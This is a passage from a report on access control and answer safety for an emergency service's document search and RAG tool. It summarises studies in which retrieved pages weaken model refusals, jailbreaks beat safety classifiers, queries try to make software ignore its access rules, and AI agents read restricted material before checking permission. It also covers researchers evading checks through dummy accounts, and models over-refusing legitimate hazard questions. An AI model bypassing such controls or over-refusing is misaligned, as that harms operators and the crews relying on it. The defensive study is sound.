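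Nobody has tested Wybitul's whole framework. Wybitul acknowledges that linking real names to questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and that certificates available in only some countries would exclude legitimate researchers elsewhere. Manual approval could help those researchers in the meantime. A tool that only lists documents does not need classification, the least certain part of the proposal, because reviewers have already given every document a tier. Classification becomes difficult again when a model writes an answer from several documents.

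### What verification would cost the example service

Wybitul estimates that a commercial identity check costs under $2 per user. For TRIPwire, CISA expected to spend $6,767 a year on staff time for 1,333 applications, or about $5 each.

| | Per user | 4,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial identity check | Under $2 | Under $8,000 |
| Checking employment references, staff time | $5.08 | About $20,300 |
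| Applicants' own time, ten minutes each | $6.45 | About $25,800 |

The applicants' time is worth more than that of the staff who check them. Even so, the whole reference check would cost about $46,000 once, or under $12 per user, plus checks on new users each year.

An identity check confirms a person's name but not their job, and the service presumably knows its own employees' names. If 3,000 of the users are on its payroll, it can confirm them from its own records and spend the money on checking the other 1,000, such as hospital staff and volunteers. Checking their references would take about $5,100 of staff time. Cost is therefore a poor reason to leave specialist documents open to anyone with a login. Excluding a responder by mistake would probably do more harm than the expense of the checks.

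### Verified access at the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict some biology capabilities to vetted users. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and in May it launched a biodefence programme based on the model, according to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. The programme gives vetted developers free access to build tools for preparedness, early detection and other defences. Qualified applicants worldwide may apply. Selected US government and allied partners with approved health or biodefence missions can also use the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, among the organisations involved.

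A separate programme covers biology research with OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and describe a purpose that fits their institution's mission. After approval, the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* call for regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organisation must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

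Anthropic uses verification to decide which version of a model a user gets. The public Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted organisations, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. In late November 2026, life scientists could apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which is the loss of privacy that Wybitul describes. An emergency service using Mythos would have to accept that an outside company held its queries during an incident.

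None of these programmes is designed for fire crews. Public health teams can apply to OpenAI's biodefence programme, but a hazmat officer who wants help at a scene is neither a researcher nor a developer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August 2026 that the Fable models would continue to block professional biology queries because of their dual-use risks. A service that builds its tool on such a model might find that it refuses questions the service's own rules allow. The service should test for this before buying, and ask whether the company would approve it as an organisation.

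An access rule can fail when the provider lacks the user information needed to apply it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The operator of a response tool with a citizenship rule like TRIPwire's would have the same problem if it had never recorded users' citizenship.

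Neither company appears to have published figures on how many harmful users its checks stop or how many legitimate users they turn away. But OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Emergency override

An emergency override gives a user immediate, temporary access beyond their normal rights, and somebody reviews it afterwards. The emergency exception for chemical-terrorism vulnerability information (CVI) is a close precedent. An override could also be limited to a single document. Accepting CISA's cover sheet for paper CVI records, *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, gave the reader immediate access only to the attached document.

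An override could work the same way at the example service. A firefighter searching for a site sees the title of a specialist document, selects the override and gives a reason. The tool opens that document for four hours and immediately alerts the duty officer. It should not require an incident number, since a crew may discover a hazard before the control room has recorded the incident. Within three days, somebody outside the crew checks whether the access was reasonable. If one user in 20 uses the override once a year, the service would have 200 reviews to do, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

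The most obvious way to abuse an override is to invent an emergency. A later review will discourage a curious colleague who would have to explain the search, but it may not discourage someone planning an attack or using a stolen account. The tool therefore has to limit what an override releases before anyone reviews it. It might open the first two documents at once and require a control-room operator to approve any more. Someone with a stolen account could then read two of the 50 specialist documents without approval, while a crew at a complicated site would have to wait only for documents beyond the first two.

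The override should be available only to verified users. If the tool does not know who is asking, nobody can review the decision afterwards.

### Shared terminals, mutual aid and offline copies

Fire stations and vehicles often have one shared computer. If the first officer on shift logs in and leaves the session open, a visitor or a colleague with fewer rights can search with that officer's access, and the query log will record the searches under the officer's name. CISA's *Terms of Service* for TRIPwire makes account holders responsible for everything done under their password and requires them to log out after each session. These rules are reasonable in an office but hard for a crew wearing gloves to follow. A vehicle's terminal could instead have its own account for responder documents and require a personal badge or PIN for specialist ones. Anyone who got into the vehicle could still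 read the responder documents.

When services help each other at incidents, known as mutual aid, the host service receives crews it has never verified. The simplest solution is for neighbouring services to accept each other's logins. Each service then relies on the other's checks, so a careless neighbour can let an impostor in. Alternatively, the incident commander can vouch for a visiting crew and give it guest access to the documents for that incident. This suits foreign teams, whose employers the host may be unable to contact, but an impostor could talk their way into guest access at a confused scene. A badge is weak proof, for the reasons CISA gave about chemical sites. Guest accounts should expire when the incident closes, because staff may forget to delete them.

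Offline copies are harder to control. Someone who has been dismissed could keep reading them by leaving the device disconnected, and a thief can copy everything on the device if it is unlocked or its encryption is weak. The service can limit what a lost or stolen device exposes by choosing what each one holds. A vehicle's device might hold all 950 open and responder documents but only three of the 50 specialist documents, one for each of the three chemical sites nearest the vehicle's station.

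The service could also make offline access expire unless the device reconnects. With a 24-hour limit, a two-day network failure would lock out every crew, probably during a major incident. A compromise is to let specialist documents expire after a week and keep the rest available indefinitely. An override on a disconnected device needs similar care because the duty officer will not receive the alert until the device reconnects, and a thief would keep it offline.

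### Insiders and stolen accounts

Verifying someone's identity does not establish what they intend. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told Gounder that the pathogens in these cases were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself, and that a link to a military institute did not make research offensive. To judge a project's purpose, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding and other evidence about the country. A fire service cannot review 4,000 people this way, and a login page cannot make such a judgement.

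Some of the researchers also used dummy accounts or intermediaries to reach models that were closed to them. Koblentz pointed out that ordinary scientists might do this to get the best tools for their work, though it might also suggest a weapons programme. Evading a check is therefore a reason to investigate someone but does not prove what they intended.

Limiting specialist documents to fewer users reduces the danger from stolen accounts. Suppose each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n accounts is stolen is then 1 − 0.999^n, which is 98% if all 4,000 users can open specialist documents and 18% if only 200 can. A second login factor, such as a code from a separate device, would lower the risk for each account, but crews need a version they can use with gloves on and without a network.

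Closing the accounts of people who have left is an easier problem, but yearly checks leave those accounts open too long. If 320 of the example service's users leave each year at an even rate, and the service checks for leavers once a year, each account stays open for an average of six months after its user leaves. On average, about 160 people who have left can still log in. If the service instead closes accounts within a day of an employer reporting a departure, that number falls to about one person. Hospitals and neighbouring services would also have to agree to report departures.

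Administrators can do the most damage because they may be able to copy the whole collection, change tiers and create accounts. The example service might have only five administrators, so it can vet each one and require a second person to approve any bulk export.

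## Enforcing access rules when documents are ranked

Once the service has labelled its documents and verified its users, software has to check each document's label against the user's access rights at every search. Ranking by TF-IDF or embeddings cannot do this, because both score relevance without regard to who is searching or why. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this a gap between relevance and authorisation, and close it with rules outside the ranker.

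### How rankers handle malicious queries

*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) measured how well six retrievers, programs that use embeddings to select passages, find harmful material. The researchers took 520 malicious queries from an existing safety test, had a language model write a matching passage for each, and mixed these passages with Wikipedia text. The weakest retriever ranked the matching passage first for 16% of the queries, and the strongest did so for 61%. The matching passage was among the first five results for 34% to 82% of the queries, depending on the retriever.

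Retrievers that were better at finding relevant passages for harmless trivia questions also tended to be better at finding them for malicious queries. The pattern is loose and comes from only six retrievers, and the best one on harmless questions came third on malicious ones. The link is still plausible, because both tasks consist of matching a passage to a question.

Two of the retrievers were built on language models trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training carried over poorly. They ranked the harmful match first for 61% and 49% of the queries.

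The percentages may be too high for real documents. BehnamGhader and colleagues warn that retrievers may favour machine-written text, and all the harmful passages were machine-written. Their collection also contained a harmful passage for every query, whereas reviewers choose what goes into the example service's index. The finding matters most for the 300 documents above the open tier, because a ranker will put them first whenever they match a query best.

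Wybitul's objection to judging requests by their wording also applies to search queries. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that applies a written policy to the user's role and their relationship to the document. It permits or denies access without reading the request, before any language model receives the text. Arceo and Narsing tested this kind of control with 90 queries worded to persuade the software to ignore its rules. Without an access filter, 62% to 80% of the queries retrieved another department's documents. With the filter, none did, because nothing in the query could change the user's rights.

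### Separate indexes

The strictest arrangement gives each tier its own index, the data structure that the tool searches. A query goes only to the indexes that the user may search, so a specialist document cannot appear in a trainee's results however well it matches. The arrangement fails if the software sends a query to the wrong index or staff put a document in the wrong one. Elastic makes the search engine used in ROCSAFE, and its *Security limitations* warns that some requests can reveal an index's name. An index should therefore not be named after a chemical site.

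Separate indexes can take a lot of storage when many roles share documents. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) found that a full index for each role took 27 times as much space as one shared index. Their method, which duplicates only some of the data, answered queries up to six times faster than a shared index with access rules in the database and used 1.4 times as much storage.

The example service has only three tiers. Separate full indexes for each group of users would hold 700, 950 and 1,000 documents, or 2,650 copies in all. Storing these would be cheap, but each open document would be in all three indexes, and an update that missed one could leave an outdated evacuation distance there.

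Storing each document once avoids this, but the tool then has to search several indexes and merge the results, which can distort TF-IDF scores. Suppose "chlorine" is in six of the 700 open documents and ten of the 50 specialist ones. Its weight is ln(700 ÷ 6), or 4.76, in the open index and ln(50 ÷ 10), or 1.61, in the specialist index. An open leaflet that uses the word twice scores 9.5 and a specialist procedure that uses it three times scores 4.8, so a hazmat officer would see the leaflet first. Calculating the weights across the whole collection fixes the order. Embedding scores do not have this problem if every index uses the same model.

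### Filtering before ranking

A service can instead keep one index and label every document with an access tier. When a firefighter searches, the software adds a condition to the query, such as "open or responder", and ranks only the documents that meet it. The firefighter's ten results are the ten highest-ranked of the 950 permitted documents.

Arceo and Narsing tested an access filter on 300 invented documents from finance, engineering and legal departments. For each version of the system, they ran 300 searches in which a user from one department looked for another's documents. At least one forbidden passage appeared in 98% to 100% of the searches without the filter and in none with it. Checking the user's identity and rights added about 19 milliseconds, roughly 1% of the two seconds that the example service allows for a list.

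Filtering first need not reduce recall. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested this on AI assistants' stored memories. Unfiltered search returned forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 result sets, while filtering first returned none in 200,000. Filtering first also raised recall at five by about 0.30 compared with unfiltered search, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

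The filter can be part of the application that users see or part of the database underneath. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated both in *Beyond Similarity Search*. The application filter, with a realistic programming error, leaked in 2 of 1,000 queries and the database filter leaked in none, a difference that could be chance. The stronger argument for the database is that it applies the rule to every query, whereas a programmer who adds a new search page to the application can forget to include the filter.

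Filtering can slow down embedding search in large collections. The software avoids comparing a query with every passage by following links between similar passages, and it may cross many forbidden ones before reaching a permitted one. According to *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025), when few items pass the filter, the most efficient method is to select those items and compare the query with each. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, likewise found that small groups are quicker to scan in full. If the example service cuts each document into 20 passages, a firefighter's search covers 19,000 passages, and comparing the query with all of them should take milliseconds.

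### Filtering after ranking

Many tools rank all documents and then remove those the user may not see. Suppose a firefighter searches for a chemical works, and six of the ten best matches are specialist documents. The other four are responder or open documents, and so are the matches in places 11 to 13, which are also relevant.

| | Filtering after ranking | Filtering before ranking |
|---|---|---|
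| Documents ranked | 1,000 | 950 |
| Results shown | 4 | 10 |
| Relevant permitted documents shown | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Recall at ten | 0.57 | 1.00 |

If one of the three missing documents warns against using water, the late filter has excluded a document that the firefighter was allowed to see.

A firefighter's search can lose six results in ten even though firefighters may open 95% of the collection. Restricted documents tend to be about the same few subjects, such as dangerous sites, so a search on one of those subjects brings up many of them together.

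The tool can compensate by fetching more candidates than it needs. To return ten results, it needs 25 candidates if 40% of them are permitted, but 100 if only 10% are. Nobody knows the right number in advance. In the *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* experiment, a late filter with 20 candidates lost no recall because forbidden items took up at most eight of the places. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many candidates as they needed, but recall at five fell from 1.000 with 100 passages to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Recall fell in proportion to the growth of the collection, as it would if the number of candidates stayed fixed.

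*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) concludes that late filtering may be the best choice when most items pass the filter. Most documents would pass for a firefighter, but in a collection of 1,000, late filtering saves too little time to justify missing a document. Microsoft's *Custom security trimming for Search in SharePoint* recommends late filtering for rules that are hard to write into a query, such as one that depends on the user's local time. A response tool might need it for a rule based on the control room's live record of which crew is at which incident.

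Late filtering is also riskier, because restricted text has already left the database when the filter runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the easiest method to build, but also the weakest and insufficient by itself. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, cites a test by Namboothiri in which late filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. However, Arceo and Narsing's late filter let no unauthorised text through. The danger probably depends on what other software handles the text before the filter removes it.

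### Checking each passage

The last point to apply an access rule is just before a passage appears on the screen or goes to a language model. A simple check compares the passage's label with the user's rights again, which catches mistakes by an earlier filter. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a more selective version that also removes details the user isn't allowed to see. Removing details from a response document carries the same risk as redaction.

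Some designs let an AI model make the access decision, which makes them less reliable. *ARBITER* (2025), one such system, was right 85% of the time, and its developers say it does not yet perform well enough to deploy. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Liu and colleagues point out that a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 in the same test.

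Newer models have a different weakness. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that AI agents, including GPT-6.2 Astra, sometimes read restricted material before checking whether they are allowed to. When told what to check, every model succeeded in at least 97.2% of the tasks with restricted material, so the models could apply the rule but did not always recognise that it was needed. Ordinary code avoids this problem because it can compare a label with a user's tier at every search, almost instantly. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) also recommends keeping such checks outside the language model.

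The methods work well together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a design that stores the most restricted material separately, filters the rest before ranking and filters again afterwards. The example service could likewise keep its 50 specialist documents in a separate index, filter the other 950 before ranking and run a final check on each passage.

### Leaks through counts, suggestions and saved answers

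Titles and extracts on a search results page come from the documents and can reveal sensitive information, so the access filter has to cover both. A two-line extract may contain the only sensitive sentence in a 40-page plan.

Result counts are easier to overlook. Microsoft recommends filtering before the search partly because filtering afterward removes results but leaves category totals unchanged. A user who sees four results beside the label "site plans (6)" may work out that restricted plans match the query. The user could then repeat the search with different substances to find out which ones those plans mention.

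Filtering documents before ranking them can still reveal information about the restricted ones. Elastic says that its engine still calculates relevance scores from the whole index, and that a restricted user can count how many inaccessible documents contain a given word. A user could do this, for example, if the engine used the basic TF-IDF formula. If "chlorine" is in 20 of the example service's 1,000 documents, its weight is 3.91. A member of the public who knows the size of the collection can calculate from that weight that 20 documents contain the word. If only six of them appear in their results, the other 14 must be in higher tiers. The service can prevent this by hiding the scores and allowing ordinary users to search only through its own page, which does not accept the engine's more technical requests.

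Suggestions that appear as someone types can reveal words from restricted documents. Microsoft does not support autocomplete for labelled collections in Azure AI Search because the feature cannot yet enforce the labels. Autocomplete would be useful to responders because chemical names are hard to spell, so the tool could draw its suggestions from open documents and a public list of substances instead. If the tool asks which of several sites a user means, it should list only the sites that user is allowed to see.

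Many tools save answers to respond faster to repeated questions. If the software files answers only by the question's wording, a trainee who repeats a hazmat officer's question gets the officer's answer. The software should therefore also file each answer under the user's access rights, and delete it when a label changes. Conversation history creates a similar problem on a vehicle's shared terminal. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking the user's rights again at every turn of a conversation.

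### Telling users that restricted documents exist

Workplace search tools often hide restricted material completely. According to SharePoint Europe, Microsoft's SharePoint normally does not reveal that an item exists to users who lack access to it. This suits personnel files but could be dangerous at an incident, because a crew cannot use the emergency override on a document it does not know exists.

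A notice that restricted documents match a search can reveal as much as a result count. If the notice appears only when the hidden text matches, a user can search for one substance after another to find out which ones the restricted documents mention.

The example service can avoid this by writing a short notice for each specialist document and treating the notice as a separate document with its own tier. The notice for a chemical works would contain the site's name, the duty officer's telephone number and a button for the override. The search would match only the notice's text, so a query about a substance would disclose nothing about the plan. Putting the notice in the responder tier would let every firefighter see it. If a site is so sensitive that even the notice would reveal too much, the control room could give the crew this information when it sends them.

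Every page shown to the public could include the same sentence, saying that responders can call the duty officer for further documents. Because the sentence never changes, readers could not infer anything from it about a particular search.

### Labels lost in passages and updates

All these filters depend on labels, and a document can lose its label during indexing. The software might split a 40-page plan into 80 passages, each of which needs the plan's tier label. In Azure AI Search, whoever sets up the index has to explicitly copy the label onto the passages. Microsoft warns that the filter will not work correctly otherwise.

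The service has to decide whether the tool treats unlabelled passages as open or restricted. Liu and colleagues tested both options. When the system treated unlabelled documents as open, it released 12.5% of the documents it should have withheld. When it treated them as restricted, it released none of those documents, and its score on ordinary questions fell by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrong labels also led the system to release 12.5%, which no rule about missing labels can prevent.

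Treating unlabelled passages as restricted reduces the risk of misuse, but it could hide a first-aid instruction from a crew. If 1% of the example service's 20,000 passages lost their labels, 200 would disappear from most users' results. The software should therefore check for unlabelled passages before each update goes live, and stop the update if it finds any.

A new label also takes time to take effect. Azure AI Search picks it up only when its indexing program next runs, and the shortest interval between runs is five minutes. When reviewers raise a document's tier, they should remove its passages immediately. They also have to change every passage, because if the program stops halfway through a plan with 80 passages, 40 keep the old tier. Budigi and Sirigiri recommend storing documents, embeddings and access rules in one database, which can make all the changes together or none of them.

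Deleted text can also remain recoverable. Liu and colleagues cite research in which embeddings marked as deleted stayed in the index, and an attacker could partly reconstruct the text from them until the index was rebuilt. The attacker needs access to the stored index, which a thief might get by stealing an offline device. After withdrawing a specialist document, the service should rebuild the index, including the copies on devices.

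Software can also ignore labels that are present and correct. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) explains that a programming error affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft issued a notice on 3 February. Checking the labels would not have revealed this fault, but the example service could catch a similar one by giving a harmless dummy document a specialist label, then searching for it from an ordinary account after every update.

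### The evidence on access filters

Liu and colleagues' survey, published in October 2026, gives the broadest view of how well these methods work. It covers 118 studies that tested a protection for a RAG system. Of these, 26 mainly measured whether the system blocked access to restricted documents or refused to answer from them, and 25 of the 26 (96%) reported a net improvement. The survey's clearest practical conclusion is that checking access early in the process is much safer than checking it late.

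The 96% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because 92% of all 118 studies reported success. Researchers had nearly always tested their own defences, and 61% of the studies reported no proper measure of statistical uncertainty. Only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the answers. The way the databases work is a stronger reason to filter early than this success rate.

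Liu and colleagues also warn that blocking unauthorised retrieval does not control what the system tells authorised users. Only 16 of the 118 studies considered an authorised user as a possible attacker.

Their own experiment shows why this matters for tools that write answers. The system could use certain documents to answer questions but was not supposed to quote them. A guard removed any run of eight words that matched the source, which completely stopped long verbatim copying. With one small model, an attacker still recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after a single question, and 48.3% after three questions, each adapted to the previous answers.

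## Controlling answers written from retrieved documents

Access filters control which documents a user's search can reach, but not what a language model writes from them. The model can combine facts from several documents, add information from its training, or refuse to answer, so the service also needs rules for what the model may write.

### RAG-Safety-Bench

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) measured how retrieved documents change a model's answers to harmful questions. It used 346 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, including 52 about explosives or about chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Five small open models, which anyone can download and run, answered the questions under four conditions: with no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and random harmless documents. Another model marked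 each response correct or incorrect.

| Model | No documents | Answer in documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Every model answered far more harmful questions correctly when the documents contained the answers. A separate test with harmless questions helps to show how much the models withheld. With the answers in the documents, Llama got 87.8% of the harmless questions right and Phi 91.9%, about twice their scores on the harmful ones. Ministral scored lower on the harmless questions (84.4%) than on the harmful ones (90.7%), so its safety training seems to have had almost no effect when the documents contained the answers.

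Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers judge the responses, and counted a response as harmful if at least two flagged it. When the models were given documents on the same topic as the question, the share of harmful responses was about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, slightly higher for Phi, and clearly higher for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given documents on the topic, it responded that they lacked the answer, then supplied instructions from its training.

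Random documents produced the safest responses, partly because the models reported that the documents didn't contain the answer. This kind of refusal offers little protection, because a better search might find the answer.

The researchers ran the test once, and they left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading model of late 2026 would give a harmful answer. They are more useful as a warning that a model's refusals without documents do not predict its behaviour inside a RAG tool.

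### Harmful answers from harmless documents

An earlier study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), found a broader effect. It tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia for each question. Most of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs, even though 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. When the paragraphs were safe, the share of unsafe answers still rose from 0.3% to 7.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

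Some of the unsafe answers put harmless information to a harmful use. One turned a text about how police track vehicles into advice on evading the police. Others added harmful material from the model's training, even though the models were told to use only the documents. When An and colleagues let the models use their own knowledge as well, the rate of unsafe answers barely changed. A service should therefore not rely on that instruction to prevent unsafe answers.

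*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, programs in which the model itself decides whether to search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without search and 85% with access to Wikipedia. Extra safety instructions raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 86% back to 97%, but with them GPT-4o-mini refused only 76%.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran the experiment most relevant to response documents, reported in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They gave eight open models web pages related to a harmful request and scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.25 with a page that argued or warned against the behaviour. A page of fire wardens' advice on evacuation and reporting led one model to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page.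 Response documents are also safety advice about dangerous subjects, so they may well have the same effect, but none of these studies tested a collection of them.

The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Pages that warned against the behaviour raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

### Disagreement about the cause

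Yu and colleagues found that a single retrieved document was enough to weaken a model's refusals, and that retrieving more documents or searching more accurately changed little. They concluded that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. They suspect that telling a model to search and summarise shifts its focus towards finishing that task and away from safety. An and colleagues also found that one document was enough, but in their test more documents made unsafe answers more likely.

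Nawal and colleagues think a page's effect depends on its topic, which prompts the model to recall related material from its training. When they replaced the relevant pages with unrelated ones, the average score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score without any page. Random documents also produced the safest answers in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents and the accuracy of the search but did not isolate the effect of unrelated text, so their results cannot rule out this explanation. The two experiments with unrelated text make it unlikely that retrieved documents make answers less safe regardless of topic.

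Related pages that lacked the answer made nearly all of Nawal's models more harmful, but only two of the five in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. The reason for this difference is less clear, but it may be the type of request. When asked a factual question, a model can reply that the documents lack the answer, but it can complete a writing task, such as drafting a threat, from its training.

How the text was retrieved also had a small effect, which fits Yu's explanation. Models that fetched a page themselves after reading the harmful request scored 2.66, compared with 2.47 for models given the same text in the prompt. A response tool can use the safer arrangement by having ordinary software run the search and put the results in the prompt.

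### Models trained without hazardous material

If some harmful details come from a model's training, one remedy is to train a model without them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents with terms linked to biological threats from a training collection and trained new models on the rest. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models showed much less knowledge of hazardous biology, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous text did not fully restore the knowledge.

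Filtering hazardous material out of the training data did not stop models from using text that a user or a search tool supplied. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so a model can explain a document about a hazard even if its training data did not cover that hazard.

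A second method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal processing. Models trained this way answered questions poorly even when the abstract they were given contained the answer. That would stop an attacker, but it would also stop a hazmat officer who needs an approved document on a pathogen explained. Further training on harmless text quickly undid the protection, so a service that trained such a model on its own procedures might remove the safeguard by accident.

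Filtered training suits a response tool better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. At the example service, the sensitivity tiers would then control most of the hazardous detail the model could use. The experiment covered only biology, and its models were small and weak by current standards, so the service would first need to find a filtered model good enough for the job.

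### Refusals of legitimate questions

A service could choose a model that refuses more questions, but that model would also refuse more questions from emergency crews. To measure over-refusal, testers need harmless questions that look dangerous.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, wrote such questions in pairs. Each of their 1,235 harmful requests, 389 of them about CBRNE, has a harmless partner with similar keywords. The team tested 14 models in English and Korean, with American or Korean names and places. The results below cover all subjects, not only CBRNE:

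| Language and setting | Harmless requests refused, closed models | Harmless requests refused, open models |
|---|---|---|
| English, American or no particular setting | 7.0% | 4.6% |
| Korean, American or no particular setting | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 14.7% | 7.9% |

The closed models, which users can reach only through the provider, refused more harmful requests than the open models and somewhat more legitimate ones. In the first row's setting, they refused 61.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 23.2% for the open models.

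The refusal rate for closed models roughly doubled from the first row to the last. A service whose crews work in several languages, or that supports foreign teams, should therefore test refusals in each language and with local place names. At the 7.0% rate, the model would refuse 140 of the example service's 2,000 yearly queries about a toxic gas. The true figure could be higher because responders ask more technical questions than many of those in the test, or lower because they give more context.

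Retrieved text can also cause a model to refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless questions with different mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused chemical questions most often. Increasing the total number of passages from three to seven, with the same pattern of harmful ones, raised refusals by roughly 20 to 25%.

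In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the same Llama model answered 41.3% of harmful questions correctly when the documents contained the answer. Retrieval can therefore make one model both less safe and less useful. The 53.4% rate probably overstates the problem for a response tool, because the researchers deliberately included harmful passages. But a model might treat a toxicity table or a list of a suit's weaknesses as harmful, so the service should test with its own documents.

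Maskey and colleagues cut Llama's over-refusal rate to 4.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it generated text. They chose the settings using part of the test set, so this figure may understate the true rate. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a service using a commercial model does not have.

### Filters that come with a commercial model

A service that builds its tool on a commercial model also inherits the provider's filters. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs for help with CBRN weapons. In a RAG tool the input includes the retrieved passages, so a document could trigger the filter even if the crew's question was harmless.

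According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early version of the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and that a newer system refuses 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the newer system saves computation by screening every exchange with a lightweight check of the model's internal activity and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

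The 0.05% refusal rate comes from ordinary traffic, which is mostly about other things, so the rate could be much higher for the example service's 2,000 queries about the gas. If one ordinary query in 200 concerns hazardous substances, and all the refusals fall on those queries, the filter refuses 10% of them. At that rate it would refuse 200 of the service's queries, compared with one at 0.05%. Some of the refusals in the ordinary traffic were presumably justified, so 10% would overstate the rate for legitimate questions even under these assumptions. The service can find its own rate only by testing.

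Providers also change their filters. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a reduction of about 85% in biology "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model instead of refusing. The announcement doesn't give the share of questions still affected. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that developers had criticised the frequent interventions. In a fallback, a crew could get its answer from a model the service never tested, so the tool should show or record when this happens.

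Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers using an older model, lists patterns that can set off false alarms, including encoded text, long instructions with complicated conditions and, in some cases, biology. A response tool can limit the first two by stripping file codes from passages and keeping its access rules in ordinary code, but it has to discuss hazardous substances. According to the page, Anthropic may exempt vetted users in scientific research and dual-use technology. The page doesn't mention emergency responders, so a fire service would have to ask whether it qualifies, as with the verified-access programmes.

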